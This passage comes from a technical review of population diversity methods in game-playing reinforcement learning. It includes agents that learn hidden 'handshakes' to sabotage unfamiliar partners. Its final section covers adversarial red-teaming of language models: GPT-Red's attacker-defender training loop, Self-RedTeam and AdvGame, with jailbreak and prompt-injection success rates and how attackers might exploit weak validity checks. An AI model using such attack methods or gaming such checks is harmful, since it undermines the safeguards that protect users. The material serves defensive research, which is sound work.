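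Conflux-PSRO automates this kind of switching. It selects a few policies that have high weight in the population's Nash mixture and differ from one another. It then trains a router to choose which of them acts in each situation, and trains a single new policy to imitate the combined behavior.

The researchers compared Conflux-PSRO with plain PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, rectified Nash response and the policy-hull method of Yao and colleagues. Conflux-PSRO reached the lowest exploitability in Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and the lowest estimated exploitability in two versions of Liar's Dice. In a more direct test, they took populations built by the policy-hull method and trained one alternative agent at each stage. At nearly every stage, the alternative won more against the population's mixture than the agent the method had originally added. In Goofspiel, the average gain was 0.2 on a scale with a maximum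 of 1.

The original additions were therefore some way from best responses, but these tests do not show that the bonus caused this. Ordinary reinforcement learning also misses the best response, and Conflux-PSRO starts from several trained policies instead of searching for a best response from scratch. As described, a round with a router also involves more training than an ordinary round. A clean test would have trained the same kind of agent with and without the bonus.

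Conflux-PSRO itself uses a diversity bonus, both when it trains the imitating policy and in the ordinary PSRO rounds between uses of the router. Removing the bonus lowered performance considerably. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that too large a bonus does harm. In Yao and colleagues' Leduc poker tests, for example, only the largest λ did worse than no bonus.

### Narrow niches

An agent can also drift off its task with no reward for difference (λ = 0) if its training leaves out the opponents that matter. Rectified Nash response runs this risk because it ignores the opponents an agent loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that it fails in games with "many extremely local niches", where a trick that beats one agent works on no other.

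Suppose an agent faces ten equally common opponents. It beats one by 0.9 and loses to each of the other nine by 0.1, so its average result is 0. Rectified Nash response trains the agent's successor only against the opponent the agent beats. If the successor learns to win that matchup by 1 but loses to each of the others by 0.3, its training score rises from 0.9 to 1 while its average against all ten falls from 0 to −0.17.

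The population can keep growing this way indefinitely. Each specialist has a new pattern of results, so the gamescape expands, and a chart of its size would look like steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues did not see this failure in their two test games, and it is unclear how common it is elsewhere.

### Differences that do not affect the result

A bonus for acting differently can reward differences that have no effect on the game. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some moment instead of learning a new way to walk. Because the robot can do this at any moment, it has a huge number of technically different policies available.

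*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) found the same problem in cooperative games, where all players share one score. In Overcooked, where two cooks make soup together, two teams may divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one team could join the other without trouble, but a measure that compares actions counts the teams as completely different.

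The game Blind Bandits isolates the effect. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. They earn a score of S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, whatever their other moves are. They earn a score of G only if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and all their other moves are left. With three moves each, players who choose at random earn S in a quarter of games and G in one of 64.

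Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of teams with ADAP, a method that rewards differences in action probabilities. Both teams almost always settled on S, because there are many different ways to earn it. The researchers then tried another measure, the second team's own score minus the score of a team that mixed its players with the first team's. Any strategy that earned S was now worth S − S = 0, and the second team consistently learned to earn G.

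Rewarding irrelevant differences also hurt performance in Overcooked. ADAP populations of eight contained a few excellent teams and others that scored nothing, even after the researchers had cut the bonus far below its usual weight. They then trained a single agent to imitate all the teams in a population while scoring well. When paired with a copy of itself, the agent trained on the ADAP population served an average of 2.75 dishes in one kitchen and 1.90 in another, compared with 4.36 and 3.47 for an agent from plain self-play. It probably did worse because it imitated useless teams, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

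### Partners that sabotage the game

Subtracting the score of mixed teams solves the problem of irrelevant differences but leads to a stranger one. Researchers want varied partners in cooperative games for much the same reason that they want varied opponents in competitive ones. An agent that has practised with only one partner often fails with a stranger, as the laser tag agents did. In LIPO, the method introduced by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, each team maximises

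score with its own members − λ × score with members of other teams.

Researchers call these two scores self-play and cross-play. Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, so a low cross-play score looks like a good sign of diversity. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, their agents learned to prefer different dishes, and an agent trained with that population worked better with unfamiliar partners.

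But a team can also get a low cross-play score by recognising strangers and sabotaging the game with them. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this could happen in Overcooked. A cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start. A teammate knows to pick it up, and the two then cook normally. A stranger leaves it there, so the cook stops cooperating. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the team's own score, because teammates always answer it and never trigger the sabotage.

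The inequality therefore gives no protection here, because it limits only how much a team can lose with its own members. A saboteur may lose nothing with them and still be worthless as a training partner.

Cui and colleagues measured sabotage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints and try to play cards in order, and the maximum score is 25. Playing a card that doesn't fit the order loses the team a life, and losing all three lives ends the game with a score of 0.

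As a baseline, Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simplified form of LIPO. Each new agent played three-quarters of its games with itself and the rest with a fixed agent, and its reward was reversed in the games with the fixed agent. It scored almost 24 with itself and practically 0 with the fixed agent. That result could have meant that the two agents had learned incompatible conventions. To check, the researchers counted the cards that the new agent played even though hints had already shown them to be unplayable.

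| Fixed agent to differ from | Knowingly unplayable cards per game, baseline | With ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (prefers hints about numbers) | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot (prefers hints about colours) | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot (imitates people) | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL (avoids arbitrary conventions) | 2.04 | 0.09 |

OBL playing with itself makes about 0.06 such plays per game, as mistakes or gambles. The baseline's figure for Color Bot probably understates the problem, because a colour hint often leaves open whether a card is playable, and the strict count ignores the cards that agent played without any hints about them. The baseline agents also played 1.57 unplayable cards per game with partners they had never trained with, so they had apparently learned to sabotage games with any partner but themselves.

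ADVERSITY, the researchers' own method, prevents the learner from working out whom it is playing with. At each step of training, the method simulates the next moves with a partner chosen at random, either the fixed agent or the learner itself. If it picks the fixed agent, it draws new hidden cards as if that agent had made all the earlier moves, and reverses the reward. The learner can therefore face either partner after the same history, so it cannot reliably use a handshake to tell them apart.

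The resulting agents did badly with the fixed agent but not with every partner. The one trained to differ from Rank Bot scored about 2 with Rank Bot and about 20 with Color Bot and OBL. Cui and colleagues trained each agent in seven stages and reduced the weight on incompatibility to 0 during training, yet the final agents kept their distinct styles. The method takes a lot of computation, and it works only in games where players take turns, can see each other's actions, and have hidden information that the method can reinterpret.

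Sarkar and colleagues wanted a remedy for games without hidden information. In their Balance Beam game, two players stand on a line with five positions, and each must move twice, by one or two positions each time. They score a point each time they land on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. No sensible convention includes stepping off the line, so doing so is an easy sign of sabotage.

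CoMeDi adds a third kind of practice, called mixed-play. The game begins with moves drawn at random from the new team and an old one. It then switches without warning to the new team alone, playing for the normal reward. A player who reacts to an odd opening by ruining the game now loses points. The weight β sets how much mixed-play counts.

| β | Score with own team (maximum 2) | Score with the earlier team | Mixed games in which a player stepped off | Mixed games with a perfect score |
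|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the new team scored well below perfect even when its members played with each other, so here the handshakes did hurt its performance. With too much mixed-play, it often copied the earlier team.

The effect also appeared when the agents played with people. Twenty-five paid participants played Overcooked with agents trained on different populations. In the kitchen that required the most coordination, they averaged 3.68 dishes with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with an agent whose training population had no mixed-play, 2.24 with the agent based on ADAP, and 2.08 with the one based on plain self-play. This is the clearest sign that training with badly behaved partners harms the agent that people eventually use. But much of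 the variety went unused. When the researchers matched the CoMeDi agent's situations in these games to its eight training conventions, three of the conventions were never the best match.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) points out that LIPO trains all its teams at once, which can make learning unstable, whereas CoMeDi trains them one at a time and freezes the earlier ones.

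Both remedies hide the partner's identity. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not always prevent sabotage. In the following game, each player makes a single move, so there are no earlier moves to recognise a partner by. Both players receive the number in the table.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
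| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two teams could play (A, C) and (B, E). Each would score 1, and mixed teams would score 0. If the first team plays D instead of C, it still scores 0.9, but its second player scores −1 with a partner who plays B. D is worse than C whatever the partner does. Under the LIPO objective, the two teams' total is 2 if the first team plays C and 1.9 + λ if it plays D, so the objective favors sabotage when λ is above 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues used a λ of 0.25 in their experiments.

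They also found sabotage in larger games. In a small Overcooked kitchen, CoMeDi teams scored 220 with their own members and 2 in mixed pairs. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish, although a gap this large would normally suggest very different strategies. Agents trained under a constraint against sabotage scored 240 both with their own team and in mixed pairs, so there seems to be little real variety to discover in this kitchen. In a coin-collecting game, the researchers added a square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, and CoMeDi agents learned to use it against strangers.

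These results conflict with the success that Sarkar and colleagues had in Overcooked. The two groups used different implementations, which may explain part of the difference. Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation, because Sarkar and colleagues found CoMeDi fairly robust to its settings.

Charakorn and colleagues' objective can also give the wrong population a higher score even without sabotage. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which partners must meet in a corner of a grid. A population with a team for each of the four corners scores 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on incompatibility. A population with two teams for one corner and two for another scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. An agent trained with the second population never practises with partners who head for the other two corners.

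## Keeping the population varied and the final agent on task

The simplest way to keep a diversity bonus from making an agent worse at its task is to train the agent people will use without the bonus and have other agents play the unusual strategies. This doesn't help when the varied agents must also perform well, so researchers have set a minimum task score for each agent, stored many strategies in one network that can play any of them on request, and merged several policies into one.

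### Exploiters that nobody deploys

AlphaStar's exploiters may settle on specialist strategies that, as Vinyals and colleagues note, are not necessarily robust. This does little harm because exploiters never play outside the league. The main agent faces these strategies only in its opponents, so its reward favours learning to defend against them, and favours copying them only if they win games. That reward includes no diversity bonus, so the main agent isn't rewarded for giving up task performance for variety, however odd the exploiters become.

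Training exploiters takes a lot of computing power. Each of the twelve agents training in AlphaStar's league had 32 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three-quarters of the hardware went to agents that nobody would use. Han and colleagues gave their main agent 32 GPUs and each of its eight exploiters 8, but the exploiters still used two-thirds of the training hardware. *Minimax Exploiter*, a 2023 paper, tries to reduce the computation needed with exploiters that learn from less data.

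Separating the roles doesn't ensure that the exploiters differ from one another. Han and colleagues tried exploiters that always continued from their most successful predecessor. When the training periods were too short, the league kept gaining strong players with similar strategies from these exploiters, which abruptly changed the main agent's estimates of its chances. One way to keep the exploiters' strategies different is to assign them build orders, as Huang and colleagues did in ROA-Star.

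A league does not guarantee a robust main agent either. In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, researchers trained league agents for more than 600 million steps and then trained a new attacker against each. The attackers won 94% of the time, whichever side of the screen the league agent played on. If there were no draws, that means an exploitability of at least 0.88. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing their low kicks. The researchers still concluded that league training and PSRO can improve robustness, but the league agents remained far from robust.

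### A floor under the task score

A walking robot might need several gaits in case one stops working, and each of them has to be good. For problems like this, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, replace the weighted sum of task score and difference with a constraint:

maximise Diversity(π_1, …, π_n) subject to J(π_i) ≥ αJ* for every i.

Here J is a policy's task score, J* is the best achievable score, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, strategy A wins 62% of games and the more unusual strategy B wins 55%. With α = 0.9, the floor is 0.9 × 62% = 55.8%, so B is excluded however different it is. B becomes acceptable only when α is 0.887 or less. In contrast, a bonus with a weight above 0.0875 would have selected B.

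To enforce the floor, DOMiNO (short for "diversity optimization maintaining near optimality") gives each policy the reward

diversity reward + μ × task reward

and adjusts the multiplier μ during training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η[αJ* − J(π)]),

where η is a small step size. If the policy scores below the floor, the bracket is positive and the task gains weight. If the policy scores above it, the task loses weight and the policy can afford to be more unusual. Nobody knows J* in advance, so one policy in the set receives only the task reward, and its average score stands in for J*.

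The example also shows why the multiplier has to keep moving. A has a difference score of 0.1 and B has 0.9, so the two are equally attractive at μ = 0.8/0.07, or about 11.4. Below that value the agent plays B, misses the floor by 0.8 percentage points, and μ slowly rises. Above it the agent plays A, clears the floor by 6.2 points, and μ falls almost eight times as fast. If these are the only two strategies, the agent can't always play B, but it still plays B about 89% of the time, and its average win rate equals the floor of 55.8%.

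No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture. At any weight other than 11.4, one strategy scores higher and the agent learns to play only that one. At 11.4 every mixture scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to learn the right proportions. Zahavy and colleagues make the same point about constrained problems in general, and call the belief that the right fixed weight will solve them the "scalarization fallacy".

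The floor depends on how wins and losses are scored. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, winning 62% of games gives a score of 0.24. The floor at α = 0.9 is then 0.216, which corresponds to winning 60.8% of games instead of 55.8%. If the best score is negative, the floor lies above it and even the best policy fails. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), which describes the same method, notes that the method assumes a positive score. This matters in symmetric zero-sum games, where an agent playing an equilibrium strategy scores 0 on average against an opponent that does the same.

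Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO on simulated bodies, mainly a two-legged walker that earned reward for standing. They compared policies by their average joint positions and velocities, and pushed each policy away from the one most like it. With α = 0.9, ten policies all learned to stand well, but in different ways. They stood on both legs, on either leg, with one leg lifted forwards or backwards, with the legs spread, and while stamping. Lowering α produced more variety, and larger sets scored about as well on the task as smaller ones. A fixed weight was much harder to set, because small changes turned very different but useless policies into good but nearly identical ones.

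The variety helped when the researchers disturbed the walker, for example by repeatedly disabling two of its joints. They tried each of the ten policies for ten episodes and kept the best. That policy scored 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy trained only on the task when the disturbances were large, and about the same when they were small. This benefit requires being able to try all ten policies before committing to one. The disturbances also came from a fixed list, not from an opponent looking for weaknesses.

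### A team of chess players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, applied similar ideas to chess, but with a fixed weight instead of a floor. They turned AlphaZero into a team of ten players that share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 earns reward only for winning. The other nine also earn reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from the most similar teammate. That reward is multiplied by

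1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³,

where ℓ is the distance from that teammate and ℓ₀ is a target distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, 0 at the target and −7 at twice the target. A player that is different enough can therefore concentrate on winning, and one that strays too far gets pulled back. This limits how much difference pays, but it doesn't guarantee any particular standard of play.

The players developed different styles. For instance, they castled at different times and preferred different moves in common openings. Across 3,233 openings, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player searched 400 possible continuations, as in training. Searching 100,000 continuations reduced the average to 1.65.

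The researchers then matched the team against an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same total number of games. The games started from 74 openings chosen to favor one side, because evenly matched programs would otherwise draw too often.

| Who plays for the team | Win rate | Elo gain over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | 54.25% | 30 |
| Player with the best record in that opening | 57.18% | 50 |
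| Best player for each opening, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

The gain of 50 Elo points is harder to obtain in practice because the researchers chose the player for each game using every player's results in 499 other repetitions of the same opening against the same opponent. A team facing a new opponent would not have those records.

Player 0's gain doesn't depend on such information and is more relevant to anyone who wants a single agent. Player 0 became stronger than AlphaZero even though it got no reward for being different. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that it learned from more varied games and from playing its teammates. But more elaborate ways of choosing opponents brought no substantial improvement over plain self-play, perhaps because chess is close to transitive. Much of player 0's gain may therefore come from sharing a network with the other players. Its higher Elo rating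 also doesn't show that player 0 is harder for an attacker to beat.

Chess puzzles came closer to testing for blind spots. Zahavy and colleagues collected five sets of positions that chess programs misjudge and let each player search up to 100 million continuations. A rule that used search statistics to choose one player's answer solved 9.2% more puzzles than player 0 on a set of about 200 hard puzzles, 1.7% more on another set, and about the same number on the other three. Results were clearly better when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it, so the rule often chose a wrong answer when another player had found the right one.

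Training on the difficult positions themselves helped far more than using a diverse team. In a smaller version of the experiment, AlphaZero solved 3.6% of 53 positions that chess players had composed to trick computers. After self-play that started from those positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96%. Choosing among the players of a diverse team added only 2.9% on the same set. The training helped mostly on similar positions. AlphaZero solved 88% of held-out positions after training on others from the set, but only 12% when it trained on one position and faced a dissimilar one. A diverse team is therefore mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which positions will cause trouble.

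### One network for a whole population

Sharing a network also means that new policies don't have to relearn the basics of the game, as they do in PSRO. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022), short for neural population learning, stores an entire population in one network. The network chooses its action based on the agent's observations and a strategy code, which lists how often the agent will face each member of the population. A different code makes the network play a different strategy. If the code for the fourth member gives a third of the weight to each of the first three, the network learns the best response to that mixture.

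All members train at the same time, and the method updates their codes as their results change. In the PSRO-based version, each member's code is the Nash mixture of the members before it. Two members with the same code are the same policy, so the number of distinct strategies grows only when a new member enters the Nash mixture and gives the next member a new opponent to beat.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players walk around a grid, collect items and then compare what they hold. Each player sees only a small area ahead. The first three members each learned to collect one kind of item. The fourth learned to watch its opponent and collect the counter, and the fifth learned to deceive the fourth. Allowing more than eight members brought little further improvement.

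A NeuPL population of eight beat PSRO populations of the same size in relative population performance, even when PSRO had twice as much training. Another test suggests that shared skills explain the advantage. New agents that started from random weights never learned to beat the Nash mixture of the first four or seven members, even after long training, but agents that inherited part of the trained network did. This is also a reason to distrust attacks from scratch, since they missed weaknesses in the mixtures.

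Fixing the code switches off the variety when the agent is in use. AlphaStar's main agents did something similar when they played online without a build order. But it isn't obvious which code to fix. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, once the first three members play rock, paper and scissors, every response to their equal mixture scores 0. The fourth member can therefore converge on any strategy, including always playing rock, and Liu and colleagues point out that it need not be an equilibrium strategy. Even if the mixture of members is safe, a single code can select a policy that is as exploitable as possible.

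A shared network also has no frozen opponents, because training one member can change how the others play. A strategy that once exposed a weakness may change or disappear. Keeping occasional frozen copies would solve this, but it would require the storage and bookkeeping that the shared network was meant to avoid.

### Switching between policies and merging them

Conflux-PSRO uses a router to switch between policies within a game. To choose those policies, it shortlists the ones with the most weight in the population's Nash mixture, keeps the top one, and then repeatedly adds the shortlisted policy that differs most from those already chosen. The shortlist works much like a performance floor, since a policy must be useful before its difference counts.

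The router learns by trial and error which policy to use. Copies of the chosen policies keep learning alongside it. Against fixed opponents, the best possible router does at least as well as the best of its policies, since it could choose that policy every time. This guarantee doesn't hold against an opponent that adapts to the router.

Distillation, which trains a single policy to imitate the router, loses little performance. Huang and colleagues found that in Leduc poker and Goofspiel, the distilled policy won slightly less against the population's mixture than the router did, but the population ended up about equally hard to exploit.

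The extra steps need tuning. Switching among three policies worked best in Leduc poker, and switching among five worked best in Goofspiel. Using many more made the router harder to train. The method also has to wait 10 to 20 rounds until the population contains policies worth combining. Huang and colleagues leave open how well it performs in larger games.

Conflux-PSRO adds each distilled policy back into the population, and its final product is still a Nash mixture rather than a single agent. A developer could distil one last policy without the diversity bonus, but that policy's quality would depend on what it imitated, as with the Overcooked agent that learned from useless teams.

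### Weak opponents and strength floors

A floor suits the walking robot because it may have to rely on any of its gaits. A training opponent is useful if it reveals a weakness, even if it is bad at everything else. The attacker that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, so a floor on general strength would exclude it. Suppose an attacker beats the main agent in 97% of games but beats each of nine other players in only 5%, for an average win rate of 14%. If the best player in the league averages 62%, the floor at α = 0.9 is 55.8%, so the league rejects the attacker even though the main agent had the most to learn from it.

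This supports using floors for agents that will be deployed and separate roles for agents that only test them. A floor can still be useful for the testers if it applies to the right score. For example, Han and colleagues' adaptive exploiters only had to threaten the main agent, and Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO scores a new policy by its effect on the whole population. DOMiNO's constraint could work similarly if an exploiter's task score were its win rate against the main agent. For KataGo, α = 0.9 would admit any attacker that won at least 87% of games and reward it for differing from the other attackers, which might help find something other than ring attacks.

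The argument assumes that strong players seldom find the important weaknesses. They can exploit a weakness once they know about it, but the human experts who used the ring attack learned it from an attacker that a strength floor would have excluded. If strong agents could find such attacks as easily as weak ones, excluding weak opponents would do little harm.

This approach also assumes that the main agent can learn a general defence from a few odd opponents, which KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training give reason to doubt. Games against weak specialists also use up a limited training budget.

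Some indirect evidence comes from cooperative play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an Overcooked agent with 32 partners that had each learned by self-play, plus an untrained and a half-trained version of each. Removing those extra versions, which resembles setting a strength floor, lowered the number of dishes delivered with every kind of new partner.

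| New partner | All versions in the pool | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

As expected, practice with untrained partners helped with untrained partners. More interestingly, removing the weaker versions also lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.9 in the middle row, where the test partners were mostly skilled. But the removal shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, and varying the remaining partners' networks recovered part of the loss. The drop may therefore have come from having fewer and more similar partners, not from losing the weak ones. Partners in Overcooked also have no reason to exploit each other.

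A direct test would train the same main agent in a competitive game with four different pools. The first pool would have no floor, the second a floor on average strength, and the third a floor on results against the main agent. The fourth would lose players at random until it was as small as the second. Each main agent would play the same number of training games. New attackers, some starting from random weights and some from a trained network, would then try to beat the frozen main agents. If weak specialists matter, the agent trained under the floor on average strength should be easier to beat than the one whose pool shrank at random. If the two are equally easy to beat, training against the specialists gave no particular benefit. If the floor on average strength gives the more robust agent, the games against the specialists were wasted.

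## Attackers and defenders trained together in language models

Developers look for weaknesses in a language model by red teaming, which means trying to make it misbehave. A jailbreak gets the model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, instructions planted in a web page, email or file divert the model from its user's task. People do much of the red teaming, but a second language model can also learn to attack the first by reinforcement learning while the first learns to resist.

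The defender is the model that people will use, and the attacker plays the role of an exploiter agent in AlphaStar's league. In StarCraft the rules determine who won, but here a judge, which is either a program or a third language model, has to decide whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes.

### The GPT-Red training loop

The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as a repeated loop:

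1. Draw a task and pick a defender from a population of models.
2. Choose a place where outside material enters the task, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, observe the results and submit one final attack.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it isn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
5. Let the defender carry on with its task with the attack in place.
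6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished its original task.
7. Update both by reinforcement learning.

The zero in step 4 keeps the attacker from getting credit for wins that are unrelated to its real job. An outsider might control one email but not the whole mailbox, so an attacker that won by altering the mailbox wouldn't reveal a weakness that matters. The Go attacker that benefited from computer scoring rules had a similar problem. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content, because the defender's reply would add nothing.

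Suppose invalid attacks would succeed 90% of the time and valid ones 20%. With perfect checks, the attacker gets no reward for invalid attacks and learns to make valid ones. If the checks miss a fraction m of the invalid attacks, the attacker is rewarded for 0.9m of them on average, which exceeds the 0.2 for valid attacks once m is above about 22%. The guard therefore depends on the checks catching most invalid attacks. Wallace and colleagues inspected their checks by hand and considered them highly effective.

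In smaller test runs, the attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so the attacker was not just cycling through the same strategies. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test and refine its drafts.

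### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using a population of defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, led the attacker to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

The probing matters as much as the population. Suppose there are two defenders, A and B, and three kinds of attack:

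| Attack | Success against A | Success against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Y | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Z | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker that trains only against defender A learns attack X. If it trains against both defenders but can't tell them apart, it does best by always using attack Z, which is just as narrow. Learning both X and Y, which together succeed 90% of the time, helps only if the attacker can find out which defender it faces. GPT-Red can do this because it tests its drafts before submitting one. Recognising the opponent was similarly important for the StarCraft agent ROA-Star.

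To check for specialisation, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which they take as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks.

The test measures response diversity, since it compares attacks by their results against different opponents. It provides reasonable evidence of tailoring, but some failures would occur anyway if the defenders differed in strength or an attack had succeeded partly by luck. The test also doesn't show how varied the attacks on any single defender were. A second attacker, trained against one defender with the same training budget, would have been a useful comparison.

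### GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red, which had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, to generate attacks for training its next production model, GPT-5.6. It did not deploy GPT-Red or the defenders from this loop.

To make some of the tests hard, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain and the entire agentic coding domain, in which a model works on software with many tools. Over training, the share of these held-out attacks that the model resisted rose to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set.

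In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model directly in scenarios modelled on a public competition. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red had found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The 84% and 4% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. The announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself.

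The scenarios in the 4% exercise were new to GPT-5.6, but it had already trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red. KataGo's defences also stopped the attacker they were built against, until researchers trained that attacker further. GPT-Red is a harder test than a fixed Go attacker because it can adapt its drafts to the model it is attacking. But it had never trained against GPT-5.6, so the 4% result is weak evidence of what an attacker trained to beat GPT-5.6 could do.

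OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure. The company also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. Those rounds are a more relevant test, particularly if the newer attackers learned from models as strong as Astra.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

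Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, is closer to self-play in the original sense because one model plays both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a request to rewrite. The attacker has to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. The same model then answers as the defender, and each role reasons privately before it writes.

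A judge labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. If a is the value of the harm score and b that of the refusal score, the defender earns:

| Defender's reply | To a harmful prompt | To a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | a + b | a − b |
| Harmless answer | a − b | a + b |
| Harmful answer | −a − b | −a + b |

The attacker earns the opposite amount, so this part of the game is zero-sum. A defender that refuses everything earns 2b less on each harmless prompt than one that answers properly. A further reward encourages the attacker to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

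Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified zero-sum version of the game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender less than 0, the attacker could use it every time and push the average below 0, so no such prompt can exist.

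The actual scoring doesn't quite fit the proof. If a = b, a harmful answer scores 0 when the judge considers the prompt harmless, so a score of 0 no longer guarantees a safe reply. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate on a set of adversarial prompts called WildJailbreak from 74% to 37%. Training the same model only as a defender, on fixed attacks, cut the rate to 51%. On an older set of jailbreak prompts called DAN, the rate was about 10% with both methods. A separate attack system that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the Self-RedTeam model in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

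Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker trained alone against a frozen defender came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. The attacker trained alone was also supposed to preserve the harmful or harmless character of each request it rewrote, but by the end only about 60% of its rewrites did.

### AdvGame: two models with different goals

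In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, and to making the game zero-sum. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is an unsafe defender. Their method, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, therefore trains two separate models.

AdvGame avoids a zero-sum reward because an attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can win by making the defender produce gibberish. The defender should answer harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information, and gibberish does neither. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a request as the wrong kind, either by answering a harmful request helpfully or by deflecting a harmless one. Gibberish earns the attacker little reward in either case.

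Instead of scoring a single reply, the judge in AdvGame picks the better of two, which Paulus and colleagues consider easier to do reliably. They compared the resulting defender with Self-RedTeam, starting from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The last three rows of the table list attack methods that search for a prompt against the specific model being tested.

| Attack success rate | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
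|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (fixed attacks) | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak (fixed attacks) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN (fixed attacks) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame is far ahead on everything except GCG, which produces unreadable text that AdvGame was not designed to resist. On Meta's Llama 3.1, though, Self-RedTeam did better on DAN, with 32% against AdvGame's 42% (lower is better).

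It would be natural to credit the learning attacker for AdvGame's results, but the researchers' own tests point elsewhere. They removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
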